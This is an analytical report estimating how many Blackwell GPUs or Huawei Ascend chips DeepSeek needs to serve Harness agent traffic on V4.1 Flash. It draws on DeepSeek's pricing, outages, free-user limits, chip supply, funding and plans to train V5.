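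DeepSeek runs prefill on ordinary eight-chip machines and decode on tightly connected groups of 64 to 128 chips. According to 卜, the system automatically adjusts the ratio of prefill to decode machines as traffic shifts. The smallest setup DeepSeek considers efficient has 64 GPUs for each stage.

In DeepSeek's benchmarks, one GPU processed 80,000 new input tokens per second in prefill or generated 16,000 output tokens per second in decode, 龙 reports. Zephyr puts performance in live service at about 80% of that, or 64,000 and 12,800. For the 97/2/1 mix, this gives:

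prefill: 21.3 million / 64,000 ≈ 330 GPUs

decode: 10.6 million / 12,800 ≈ 830 GPUs

The average load takes about 1,160 GPUs in total. Output makes up only 1% of the tokens but takes 71% of the hardware. In the arithmetic bound, prefill and decode required equal work, so most of the difference in hardware comes from decode's lower efficiency. At benchmark speed, a GPU performs about 1.3 petaflops of useful arithmetic in prefill but only 0.5 in decode.

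DeepSeek also disclosed that a single cluster serves 155 trillion tokens a day and brings in $38 per GPU per hour at off-peak prices. Harness's total in November was 59% of that cluster's load. 快科技's *DeepSeek把核心商业秘密也开源了* (2026) points out that DeepSeek gave neither the number of clusters nor the number of GPUs. However, the size of this cluster can be estimated from its revenue if the average price per token is known.

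Zephyr calculated that a GPU running at full benchmark speed would bring in $49 an hour with the 97/2/1 mix. Such a GPU would handle 4.1 billion tokens an hour, so the average price would be about 1.2 cents per million:

155 trillion tokens × 1.19 cents per million ≈ $1.85 million a day

$1.85 million / (24 × $38) ≈ 2,000 GPUs

Harness's 59% would then correspond to about 1,200 GPUs, close to the 1,160 from benchmark speeds. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both calculations use Zephyr's mix and speeds. DeepSeek's announcement of V4.1 Flash is better evidence. It invited anyone planning a deployment with "2,000 GPUs + a storage cluster" to get in touch, which suggests that DeepSeek plans deployments in units of about that size.

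The estimated cluster is smaller at the price implied by Harness's trial credit. At 0.73 cents per million, the 155 trillion tokens would bring in $1.14 million a day, enough for about 1,250 GPUs at $38 an hour, and Harness's share would be about 740. A lower average price means more cache hits or less output, so typical agent traffic may need less computing than the 97/2/1 mix implies.

腾讯科技's *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账* cautions that the $38 is theoretical revenue, calculated from token counts and list prices, and that DeepSeek did not say how much of the traffic customers pay for. The paid share matters for judging profits, but much less for counting GPUs, which requires only list prices and the number of tokens.

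Moving cached text should not be a bottleneck. 卜 reports that the storage system can deliver up to 10 tebibytes per second, while Harness needs about 0.9 terabytes per second on average with V4.1 Flash. The storage system's capacity is about 100 pebibytes, roughly ten times the upper estimate of what Harness needs for three days. The chip estimates don't include the power the storage servers use.

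### Huawei's chips

DeepSeek's December figures come from live traffic on Ascend 950DT machines. The average request had 98,440 input tokens, half of the replies began within 277 milliseconds, and the model then generated each reply at 137.9 tokens per second, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026). *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) puts revenue at 118 yuan ($17.60) per card per hour at off-peak prices.

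This is 46% of the $38 reported in October. If the October cluster used Blackwell GPUs and both systems handled a similar mix of tokens, about 2.2 Ascend cards would replace one GPU. Harness's average load would then need about 2,500 cards, fewer than the 3,300 from the corrected arithmetic bound.

The comparison is rough. *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the December figures cover only two hours on one day, while the October total covers a full day. If those two hours were busier than usual, the average card would process fewer tokens over a full day than the December figures suggest, and DeepSeek would need more cards.

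Independent throughput figures for the Ascend chip would help, but Shan and colleagues published only a timeline of the operations it performs when running V4. The timeline shows that Huawei's software overlaps computation and communication well, so one rarely waits for the other. Shan and colleagues also have unpublished performance numbers and planned to compare the chip with Nvidia's H200 and B200 in a later article.

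### What independent benchmarks suggest

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, runs a public benchmark called InferenceX. Its newer AgentX test replays the traffic of coding agents, with long contexts, many tool calls and bursts of subagents. SemiAnalysis spent more than $3 million on the data because its older tests sent single requests of fixed length, which left out most of what makes agent traffic different.

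SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* gives the total tokens per second one GPU can handle at different reply speeds. The B300 is a Blackwell GPU with extra memory. The last column shows Harness's 1.06 billion tokens per second divided by each rate.

| Output speed per user (tokens per second) | Total tokens per second per GPU | B300 GPUs for Harness traffic on V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 87,616 | 12,200 |
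| 50 | 71,955 | 14,800 |
| 75 | 11,247 | 94,700 |
| 100 | 8,337 | 127,700 |
| 150 | 7,588 | 140,300 |
| 200 | 4,418 | 241,000 |

Harness users get V4.1 Flash, which has about a quarter of V4 Pro's active parameters. A rough conversion from V4 Pro at 50 tokens per second gives 3,700 GPUs, about three times DeepInfer's estimate. Some of the gap probably comes from V4.1 Flash's smaller cache and from software that DeepSeek wrote specifically for this model.

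The sudden drop between 50 and 75 tokens per second is hard to explain by hardware alone. The best software also changes there, from vLLM to SGLang, so better tuning might remove much of the drop. DeepSeek's Ascend machines reply at 138 tokens per second and still bring in almost half as much per card as the October cluster, so fast replies don't have to reduce throughput as sharply as the table suggests.

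Memory matters more for agent traffic than for short requests. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, the B300 achieved somewhat higher throughput than the B200 because it has 50% more memory. The article gives cache sizes of 43 million tokens for the B300 and 22 million for the B200. The cache can increase by a larger proportion than the memory because the model's parameters take up the same space on both.

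Subagents benefit less from caching at first because each starts with a fresh context. SemiAnalysis found that when many start at once, their first requests cause long waits. A Harness user who runs many subagents therefore adds more load than one who uses the same number of tokens in one long session.

### How much the chip and the model matter

Throughput per GPU has risen quickly since DeepSeek's 2025 disclosure. LMSYS followed its H100 tests with *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025), which used an early Blackwell system. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) covers V4 Pro on the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The table converts per-server figures to per-GPU figures, assuming eight GPUs per server.

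| Test | Model and chip | New input tokens per second per GPU | Output tokens per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, May 2025 | V3/R1, H100 | 6,500 | 2,800 |
| LMSYS, September 2025 | V3/R1, GB200 | 26,200 | 13,400 |
| LMSYS, August 2026 | V4 Pro, H20 | 1,060 | 580 |
| DeepInfer, October 2026 | V4.1 Flash, Blackwell | 80,000 | 16,000 |

These tests used different context lengths, so only large differences between their results matter much. At the H20's speeds, serving Harness's average load with V4 Pro would take about 38,000 chips, about 33 times as many as with V4.1 Flash on Blackwell. NVIDIA also reports from its own comparison that its GB300 system runs up to 20 times as many V4 Pro agents per megawatt as the older H200 under one particular set of speed requirements.

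Software alone can change a hardware estimate within weeks. Shan and colleagues measured V4 Pro's throughput on the B200 at about 300,000 tokens per second per megawatt at its release in April and nearly 500,000 in early June, on the same hardware.

### Low, middle and high cases

The following cases all assume that Harness ran on V4.1 Flash, that the 92 trillion tokens include cache hits, and that a Blackwell GPU reaches 80% of DeepInfer's benchmark speeds. They differ in the mix of tokens and in the spare capacity for busy hours.

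The low case uses the output share from the TraceLab logs and the hit rate from DeepSeek's own coding traces. The high case uses the output share from Smékal's short benchmark tasks and the lower hit rate from TraceLab. In 2025, DeepSeek's peak server use was 1.23 times its average, so the low case adds 20% to the average. The middle case adds 50%, and the high case doubles the average, as if all the work fell within 12 hours.

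| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of input that hits the cache | 98.7% | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| Output as share of all tokens | 0.34% | 1% | 2.7% |
| New input tokens per second | 13.8 million | 21.3 million | 44.6 million |
| Output tokens per second | 3.6 million | 10.6 million | 28.7 million |
| Blackwell GPUs at average load | 500 | 1,160 | 2,940 |
| Blackwell GPUs with spare capacity | 600 | 1,750 | 5,900 |
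| Power for these GPUs | 1.3 MW | 3.8 MW | 13 MW |
| Ascend 950DT cards instead | 1,300 | 3,800 | 12,700 |
| Power for these cards, at most | 8 MW | 24 MW | 79 MW |

The power estimate for Blackwell assumes 2.17 kilowatts per B200, a figure from Shan and colleagues that includes cooling and other data-centre overheads. The estimate for Huawei's chips is based only on DeepSeek's planned 1-gigawatt campus, which is to hold at least 160,000 of them, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer* (2026). That works out at no more than 6.25 kilowatts per chip, which probably overstates actual consumption, since a campus also needs capacity for other equipment and for growth.

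The estimates in all three cases would be far too low if DeepSeek left cache hits out of the 92 trillion. The model would then have to compute every one of those tokens, which would take about 17,300 Blackwell GPUs at average load even if only 1% were output. The low price implied by the trial credit makes it unlikely that cache hits were left out.

If the 92 trillion tokens include cache hits, the number of GPUs needed depends most on the share of tokens that are output. Raising that share from 0.34% to 2.7% in the middle case increases the average load from about 620 to 2,580 GPUs. Lowering the cache hit rate from 98.7% to 95.7% increases the load only from about 1,050 to 1,540 GPUs.

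## What DeepSeek's prices and limits say about its capacity

DeepSeek was probably short of computing power for much of the second half of 2026. It raised its prices in August, began charging double during Chinese office hours, and in November limited free users, citing insufficient computing capacity in its notices. None of this shows how much of the shortage comes from Harness.

### From a price cut to a surcharge

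Willison noted that when V4 launched in April 2026, V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million tokens of new input and $0.28 per million of output, and V4 Pro cost $1.74 and $3.48. In May DeepSeek announced a permanent 75% discount, and rivals including ByteDance and Tencent followed, according to *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026). The discount applied to V4 Pro. In early July, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed Pro at exactly a quarter of its launch price and Flash at its April price.

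On June 29 DeepSeek emailed its API customers that it would double V4 prices during peak hours, for "better distribution of resources" and more stable service. The surcharge apparently didn't take effect in that form, since customers were still paying the old price for V4 Pro in mid-August. On August 6 the company warned of another increase that could be substantial, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek Plans Significant API Price Increases* (2026). A week later it announced higher prices at all hours, with peak prices twice the off-peak level. The purpose was to "allocate resources more reasonably", according to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026). The new prices took effect on August 17, Beijing time.

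The table shows the Flash prices in dollars per million tokens. The last column is the average price for an agent whose tokens are 95% cache hits, 4% new input and 1% output.

| Model and period | Cache hit | New input | Output | Average for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash, July | 0.0028 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.011 |
| V4 Flash, from August 17, off-peak | 0.007 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.022 |
| V4 Flash, from August 17, peak | 0.014 | 0.44 | 1.32 | 0.044 |
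| V4.1 Flash, from September 10, off-peak | 0.003 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.015 |
| V4.1 Flash, from September 10, peak | 0.006 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.030 |

The August increase doubled the price of agent work off-peak and quadrupled it at peak. V4 Pro's price for repeated text (cache hits) rose sixfold off-peak and twelvefold at peak.

A general price increase is weak evidence of a shortage, because DeepSeek had other reasons to want more revenue. It was raising money and preparing to sell shares to the public (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). The peak surcharge is better evidence because it encourages customers to move work to other hours, which helps most if the servers fill up during the working day and have room at night.

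DeepSeek cut its Flash prices in September when it released V4.1 Flash. Off-peak prices fell 57% for cache hits, 32% for new input and 9% for output. The large cut for cache hits is consistent with the new model's much smaller cache, and DeepSeek said in its launch notice for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* that the design let it serve more users at a lower cost. At the prices Franzen (2026) reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, new input costs 50 times as much as a cache hit, up from about 31 times in August.

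The shortage may have continued after the price cut. DeepSeek kept the peak surcharge, and even off-peak, agent work still cost a third more than in July. Daily Harness users then grew more than fivefold in five weeks.

DeepSeek left the price unchanged when it updated the model on October 17, and the November 13 entry in its change log lists no new model price. Competition may have discouraged another increase. Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 for new input, $0.01 for cached input and $0.50 for output. With the same mix, an agent on Luna would cost about 1.9 cents per million tokens, more than V4.1 Flash off-peak but less than V4.1 Flash at peak.

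DeepSeek said in September that it would send all V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash from September 14, as TechNode reported, but it kept V4 Pro running "in response to user demand". Some Harness users may therefore still have been on V4 Pro in November, though probably few, because agent work costs about 4.5 times as much on it. Even a small share would matter for the hardware estimate. Serving 5% of Harness traffic on V4 Pro would take about 740 B300 GPUs at the speeds SemiAnalysis measured for 50 tokens per second per user, compared with 1,160 Blackwell GPUs for the whole average load on V4.1 Flash.

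### Peak hours

Peak hours run from 9:00 to 12:00 and from 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time, Monday to Friday, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek官宣调整flash系列模型定价* (2026). That is 35 of the 168 hours in a week.

The surcharge mainly affects users in and near China. In winter, peak hours in New York are 20:00 to 23:00 and 1:00 to 5:00, so an American office pays the lower price throughout the working day. In Berlin, they cover 7:00 to 11:00, most of the morning.

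Scheduled agent tasks are easier to move to the evening than work where someone is waiting for a reply. DeepSeek's example of a scheduled task, a report every Friday at 17:00, would cost half as much at 18:00 if the user is in China. DeepSeek has not published its traffic by hour, so it is unclear how much work customers have moved.

### Limits on simultaneous requests

DeepSeek also limits how many requests an account can have open at once. Willison (2025), in *DeepSeek API Docs*, was surprised that the company then set no rate limit and only warned of delays when its servers were busy. In late November 2026, DeepSeek's *Rate Limit & Isolation* listed limits of 2,500 simultaneous requests for V4.1 Flash and 500 for V4 Pro. A request counts from when the customer sends it until the reply is complete. The server returns an error for requests beyond the limit. Creating more API keys doesn't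 help, because the limit applies to the whole account.

These limits stop a single customer from taking a large part of the service, but they are far too high to affect ordinary Harness users. If 1% of tokens are output, all Harness users together would have about 77,000 replies in progress on average, and 31 accounts at the full limit could produce as many.

The limits are also poor evidence of a worsening shortage, since DeepSeek listed the same two numbers in early July. A business can ask for a higher limit at no extra charge, though DeepSeek decides how much to grant. Customers within their limit are more likely to notice a shortage through longer waits. The server keeps the connection open while a request waits, and closes it if inference has not begun after ten minutes.

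### What 92 trillion tokens would cost

In yuan, V4.1 Flash costs 0.02 per million cache hits, 1 per million tokens of new input and 4 per million tokens of output, off-peak. If 95% of Harness's tokens are cache hits, 4% are new input and 1% are output, the daily bill is:

cache hits: 87.4 trillion × 0.02 yuan per million ≈ 1.75 million yuan

new input: 3.68 trillion × 1 yuan per million ≈ 3.68 million yuan

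output: 0.92 trillion × 4 yuan per million ≈ 3.68 million yuan

The total is about 9.1 million yuan a day ($1.4 million), or 6 yuan per user. Cache hits make up 95% of the tokens but only 19% of the bill. Without cache hits, the same traffic would cost about 95 million yuan.

The mix is an assumption. The next table gives the bill for this mix and for the mixes in the low, middle and high hardware cases.

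| Cache hits / new input / output | Yuan per million tokens | Daily bill, million yuan | Yuan per user per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.4% / 1.3% / 0.3% (low hardware case) | 0.046 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 97% / 2% / 1% (middle hardware case) | 0.079 | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| 95% / 4% / 1% | 0.099 | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| 93.1% / 4.2% / 2.7% (high hardware case) | 0.168 | 15.5 | 10.1 |
| 0% / 99% / 1% | 1.03 | 94.8 | 61.5 |

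DeepSeek's trial credit implies a price of 0.049 yuan per million tokens, close to the first row. If that price is typical for Harness users, they would pay about 4.5 million yuan a day in total, and the hardware they need is probably nearer the low case than the middle one.

These amounts are based on list prices and are not DeepSeek's costs or confirmed revenue. Some users were spending free credit, and others paid double during peak hours. If Harness traffic were spread evenly over a weekday, 29% of it would fall in peak hours and the 9.1 million yuan would rise to 11.8 million.

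### Service disruptions

Partial disruptions on November 3 and November 7 affected DeepSeek's chat service and the APIs for V4.1 Flash and V4 Pro. On November 7, chat users saw a notice that the server was busy and they should try again later. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Applies Fix After Nov. 7 Chat and API Service Disruption* (2026) reports that DeepSeek applied a fix but gives no cause for either incident.

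A longer outage was on October 15, when the website, app and API failed from 8:11 to 13:04 Beijing time. The business newspaper 21世纪经济报道 describes it in *DeepSeek成立以来首次限制免费用户* (2026) as the longest general outage in the company's history. DeepSeek compensated API customers with credit and promised to prevent a repeat. The newspaper counts 57 outages and slowdowns on DeepSeek's status page in 2026. In the first half of the year, these were mostly slow replies and occasional failed requests, but long outages became frequent from October. The newspaper takes this as a sign that DeepSeek was running out of computing power.

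The timing only partly supports that reading. Harness grew fastest in the same weeks, but the October outage began before peak hours, and November 7 was a Saturday, when DeepSeek charges off-peak prices all day. If heavy use alone had caused the failures, they should have come mostly on weekday mornings and afternoons. A software fault may have started them, and a service with little spare capacity would then have taken longer to recover.

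### Limits on free chat users

From November 15, users of DeepSeek's free app and website ran into three new limits. One stopped some users from continuing old conversations. A notice said that because of insufficient computing power, DeepSeek no longer supported long conversations that had been inactive for more than seven days, and advised users to start a new one or export the history to another app. Some users reported the same block after only 72 hours.

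The second limit is a daily quota. Some users reached it in less than two hours and saw the message "due to busy servers, your daily usage limit has been reached", as translated in Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026). DeepSeek also cut the maximum length of a single input to about 40,000 Chinese characters, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026).

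The paid API, and therefore Harness, follows separate rules, and the new limits do not apply to it.

The Chinese technology outlet 差评 explains in *没收过钱的DeepSeek，限个流就成罪人了？* (2026) why blocking idle conversations saves computing power. Once DeepSeek has deleted a conversation's stored results from its disk cache, even a one-word message makes the model process the whole history again. 差评 estimates that reviving a 200,000-character conversation after a week puts as much load on the servers as 15 to 40 ordinary turns in the same conversation.

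DeepSeek's API prices give a similar ratio. Processing a 200,000-token history from scratch costs 0.2 yuan. When the history is cached, an ordinary turn with 500 new input tokens and 500 output tokens costs about 0.0065 yuan, or about 1/31 as much. The 72-hour block that some users reported also matches the minimum time that V4.1 Flash's cache keeps its main results, which suggests that DeepSeek set the block with the cache in mind.

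DeepSeek had already restricted free users in May, when it limited how quickly they could resend a request and stopped file uploads in the chat's expert mode. 21世纪经济报道 describes those measures as aimed at people who ran automated programs through the free service. The November limits, which were still in force on November 20, affect anyone who writes long texts, works through long documents or continues a role-play for weeks.

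### What could be behind the shortage

DeepSeek has confirmed very little beyond the notices. By November 17, it had not published general rules for the quotas, given a date for lifting them or explained what was using up its capacity.

Free chat is unlikely to be the main load. If 50 million people a day used it like the chatbot user in the earlier baseline, their traffic would need about 190 Blackwell GPUs on average at the speeds assumed for DeepInfer. That is a sixth of the estimate for Harness. Longer reasoning would increase the number, perhaps severalfold, but limiting light users would still free little capacity. This may be why the new rules hardly affect people who ask a few questions a day.

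Agents are a more likely source of the pressure on capacity, and Harness alone grew fast enough to add significantly to it. If tokens per user stayed constant, its growth between October 7 and November 4 added about 66 trillion tokens a day. In the middle hardware case, serving them takes about 1,260 Blackwell GPUs, including spare capacity. Few companies could add that many in four weeks, and it would be especially hard for DeepSeek, which has limited access to Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek introduced the free-user limits eleven days after this period ended.

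Other customers' agents use the same servers. 21世纪经济报道 points to WorkBuddy, Tencent's office agent, whose token use grew fiftyfold between its launch in March and the end of October. Tencent can run DeepSeek's open models on its own cloud, but the newspaper says cloud companies usually send requests to DeepSeek's official API when their own machines are full. WorkBuddy failed during several of DeepSeek's outages, so at least some of its traffic must depend on DeepSeek's servers, though the outages don't show how much. Demand for V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter also nearly quadrupled between mid-September and mid-November, so the growth was not confined to Harness.

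Training could leave less computing power for all of these users. An industry insider told Yicai Global that DeepSeek may have to choose between training, the paid API and free chat. Yicai reports that founder Liang Wenfeng told investors in July that the team knew how to train its models but was held back by a lack of computing power. Liang also described short-term commercial opportunities as small compared with the long-term goal of artificial general intelligence. A company with these priorities might well limit free chat before it slows training. But nobody outside DeepSeek knows how it divides its chips, and there is no direct evidence that it moved any from inference to training in November.

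Some users suspect that DeepSeek imposed the limits to prepare for a paid subscription. A developer had earlier found code for managing quotas on DeepSeek's website, along with references to a "Coding Plan". But unfinished code is weak evidence of a launch. If DeepSeek wanted to sell subscriptions, it would have had good reason to offer one as soon as it imposed the quotas, yet it offered none, even to users who said they were willing to pay.

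差评 argues that a subscription would make matters worse, because heavy users would cost more than their monthly fee. It cites a customer on Anthropic's $200 plan who used 11 billion tokens in a month, worth about $35,000 at API prices. On DeepSeek, 11 billion tokens of agent work would cost about $163 off-peak at the 95/4/1 mix, so the loss would be smaller but still heavy on a cheap plan. A flat fee would also remove users' price incentive to avoid peak hours.

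DeepSeek has instead made it easier for chat users to pay by the token. On November 13, two days before the limits appeared, it opened the app's web search, file reading and voice functions to developers through the API. It also released an open-source chat program that can import a user's DeepSeek history. Someone whose old conversation no longer opens can continue it there with an API key. The servers do the same work either way, but a user who pays for each token has a reason to keep the conversation short.

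## Where DeepSeek's additional computing power could come from

DeepSeek's largest reported expansion is a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 Huawei chips, but it is not expected to be even partly running before late 2027. Until then, Harness can grow only as fast as DeepSeek finds chips elsewhere or gets more tokens out of the ones it has.

### What DeepSeek has now

DeepSeek has not disclosed which chips it has, or how many it owns and how many it rents. It has given GPU counts only for single jobs. It trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *A look at the unbelievable Nvidia GPU that powers DeepSeek's AI*, and used about 1,800 to serve users on the day in 2025 described earlier. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H800, and often shared computing resources with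 High-Flyer, founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund. These older chips probably do little of the Harness work, since DeepInfer does not run on them.

The only figure for DeepSeek's Huawei chips comes from a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, which Cunningham (2026) examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. Liang reportedly said at the meeting that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. Bloomberg had not verified the posts about the meeting, according to Fortune (2026). Cunningham finds the four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference, which makes the remark plausible but does not confirm the number of chips.

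An allocation of 16,000 chips would be about four times the middle estimate of what Harness needed in November. If the 16,000 figure is right, DeepSeek's shortage means that other work takes up most of these chips, that Huawei had not delivered them all, or that the middle estimate is too low.

DeepSeek's software is firmer evidence of which chips it uses, though not of how many. DeepSeek already serves live traffic on the Ascend 950DT, one of Huawei's newest chips, and DeepInfer's support for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs suggests that DeepSeek has access to those too. A senior US official told Reuters in February that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell GPUs despite the US export ban (TBPN Digest, *Deepseek's next model reportedly trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). Unnamed sources had earlier linked the company to a smuggling ring, but Nvidia called such accounts far-fetched,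 according to Tom's Hardware.

### The Inner Mongolia plan

Most of what is known about the new data centre in Ulanqab comes from people who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. They said DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips there for inference and has no current plans to use them for training, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). The site would eventually draw roughly a gigawatt. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, it would be partly operational in late 2027 or early 2028, and DeepSeek has not acknowledged the project. It is unclear whether DeepSeek has signed a contract for the chips.

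Huawei is the only source DeepSeek has named. DeepSeek said a shortage of high-end computing power limited V4 Pro's throughput, and that it expected to cut the price substantially once Huawei shipped large numbers of Ascend 950 "supernodes", which are large groups of chips with fast links (CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026)). Index.vn reports that DeepSeek expected this in the second half of 2026. In August DeepSeek raised V4 Pro's price instead, so the chips had probably not arrived in the numbers it needed.

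The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor and different memory. The table uses data from Epoch AI, a research group, to compare their specifications with those of Nvidia's B300. The prices are Epoch AI's assumptions.

| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed at 4-bit precision, petaflops | 2 | 2 | 13.5 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 1.6 | 4 | 8 |
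| Memory, gigabytes | 128 | 144 | – |
| Price | – | about $20,000 | about $40,000 |

The 950DT has about a seventh of the B300's peak speed but half its memory bandwidth, at about half the price. Memory bandwidth often limits decode, the stage that generates replies, so the two chips may offer similar value for money for that work. The 950DT would be much worse value for work that depends mainly on arithmetic.

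Huawei cannot make many 950DTs because they need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor, and Chinese manufacturers produce little of it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will have enough memory for about 320,000 of the chips in 2026, assuming they are a 96-gigabyte version. A quarter of them would use smuggled memory. DeepSeek's planned order is half of that estimated output.

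ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all approached Huawei about new orders after the V4 launch, according to Reuters' *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch* (2026). Huawei could therefore take more than a year to fill DeepSeek's order, as 凤凰网's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026) reports. Supply should improve during 2027, because CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding production of high-bandwidth memory.

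The 950PR is easier to get than the 950DT because it uses a more common type of memory. Huawei reportedly plans to ship 750,000 950PRs in 2026. The 950PR's lower bandwidth matters less for processing input (prefill) than for generating output (decode), so DeepSeek could use 950PRs for input and keep the scarce 950DTs for output. In the middle estimate, decode takes 71% of the hardware. If the split is similar on Ascend chips, moving prefill to 950PRs could let the same number of 950DTs handle about 1.4 times as many tokens.

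Electricity is unlikely to limit the first 160,000 chips. Cunningham calculates that 16,000 Huawei chips in existing CloudMatrix 384 systems draw about 23 megawatts. At that rate, 160,000 chips would draw about 230 megawatts, leaving most of the planned gigawatt for later expansion.

### Nvidia chips and rented machines

Nvidia's chips would add capacity faster. In Cunningham's model, one GB300, the GPU in a Blackwell system, does about as much inference as three Huawei 950DTs, so 10,000 GB300s would do the work of about 30,000 950DTs. But The Next Web notes that nobody can legally sell Nvidia's most capable chips in China. A press report copied into a defence forum's *Artificial Intelligence thread* also describes Nvidia's advanced products as still banned from entering the country. DeepSeek may get some anyway, but it can't plan a large data centre around chips it can't legally order.

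Renting avoids the wait for a new building, but other companies want the same machines. When SemiAnalysis looked for rental capacity earlier in 2026 for *The Great GPU Shortage*, half the providers it asked had no Hopper GPUs left, even for a customer who wanted only 64. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

Chinese cloud companies offer V4 on their own machines, but they buy Ascend chips from the same limited supply as DeepSeek. They probably have little computing power to spare at busy times, when they reportedly pass requests on to DeepSeek's API. DeepSeek's ties to some of them could still help. Its new investors include Tencent, China Mobile and China Telecom, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). All three run data centres, but it is not public whether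 any of them has promised DeepSeek computing power.

### Other providers and better software

Other companies can serve some Harness users because DeepSeek's models are open-weight. Each user who connects Harness to another provider of these models frees capacity on DeepSeek's machines, but DeepSeek loses the revenue and the user usually pays more. This moves the load to companies outside China that can buy Nvidia's best GPUs, or to Chinese companies that compete with DeepSeek for Huawei's chips.

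Better software is the quickest way to add capacity. If a new model or a new version of DeepInfer halves the hardware needed per token, DeepSeek can serve twice as many tokens on the same chips. According to Epoch AI, the choice of inference software can change performance on the same hardware more than tenfold. Huawei's programming tools are much less mature than Nvidia's, so there may be more room for improvement on its Ascend chips. But each improvement raises capacity only once, and cheaper tokens encourage people to run more agents, which increases demand.

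DeepSeek is also developing its own inference chip with the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, according to reports cited by The Next Web. SMIC also makes Huawei's Ascend chips, and Domain-b's *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China’s AI race* describes SMIC's advanced production capacity as limited. DeepSeek's own chip could therefore compete with its Huawei order for space in the same factories.

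### Paying for the chips

DeepSeek had no outside investors before 2026. Its first funding round closed in June and raised $7 billion, Fortune reported. Liang contributed 40% of that, according to The Low Down. In July the company paused talks on a second round, partly because leaks had frustrated Liang. By late August it was again close to a deal, for about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation of $74 billion before the new money (China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $7.4 Billion Funding Round at $74 Billion Valuation* (2026)).

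The round grew to $15 billion and closed in October, according to the Wall Street Journal report summarised in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026), again citing an unnamed source, lists model training, computing infrastructure and recruitment as the purposes. DeepSeek did not comment. The official registration records that Yicai Global cites are better evidence that the round took place, because they name the investors.

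DeepSeek's two funding rounds total about $22 billion. At Epoch AI's assumed price, 160,000 950DTs would cost $3.2 billion, but the buildings, networks and power supply would add a lot to that. Epoch AI estimates that another Chinese site, which is to use Ascend 950 chips in its newest building, costs $13.3 billion for 351 megawatts of computing equipment. At the same cost per megawatt, 230 megawatts would cost about $8.7 billion and a full gigawatt about $38 billion. The two rounds could therefore pay for the first 160,000 chips, but not for the whole campus.

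DeepSeek's revenue can't fill the gap yet. The Information put its annualised revenue at $400 million or more while DeepSeek was negotiating the second round. At list prices, the November Harness traffic would bring in roughly another $500 million a year, before the cost of serving it. The shortfall helps explain why DeepSeek is preparing to sell shares to the public. China Money Network reports that the company could apply to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, an exchange for technology companies, as early as the end of 2026 and begin trading in 2027.

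### Training V5 on the same chips

In September, Bloomberg's sources said that DeepSeek had no plans to train models on the 950DT. Two months later, the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported, citing several industry sources, that DeepSeek would train its next major model, V5, on Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes the Ascend 950 as the main training hardware. DeepSeek may have changed its plans, or it may intend to train on Ascend chips other than those meant for Ulanqab.

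Either way, V5 would draw on Huawei's limited output. DeepSeek has not published V5's size, but Cunningham's estimates for Kimi K3, a Moonshot AI model with 104 billion active parameters, give an idea of the scale. Kimi K3's final training run would take about 49 days on 50,000 950DTs, or 33 to 146 days depending on failures and how well the chips are used. That run may account for a fifth or less of a development programme's computing, because researchers also test designs, train smaller versions and refine the finished model. Cunningham therefore estimates that such a programme would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips for much of a year.

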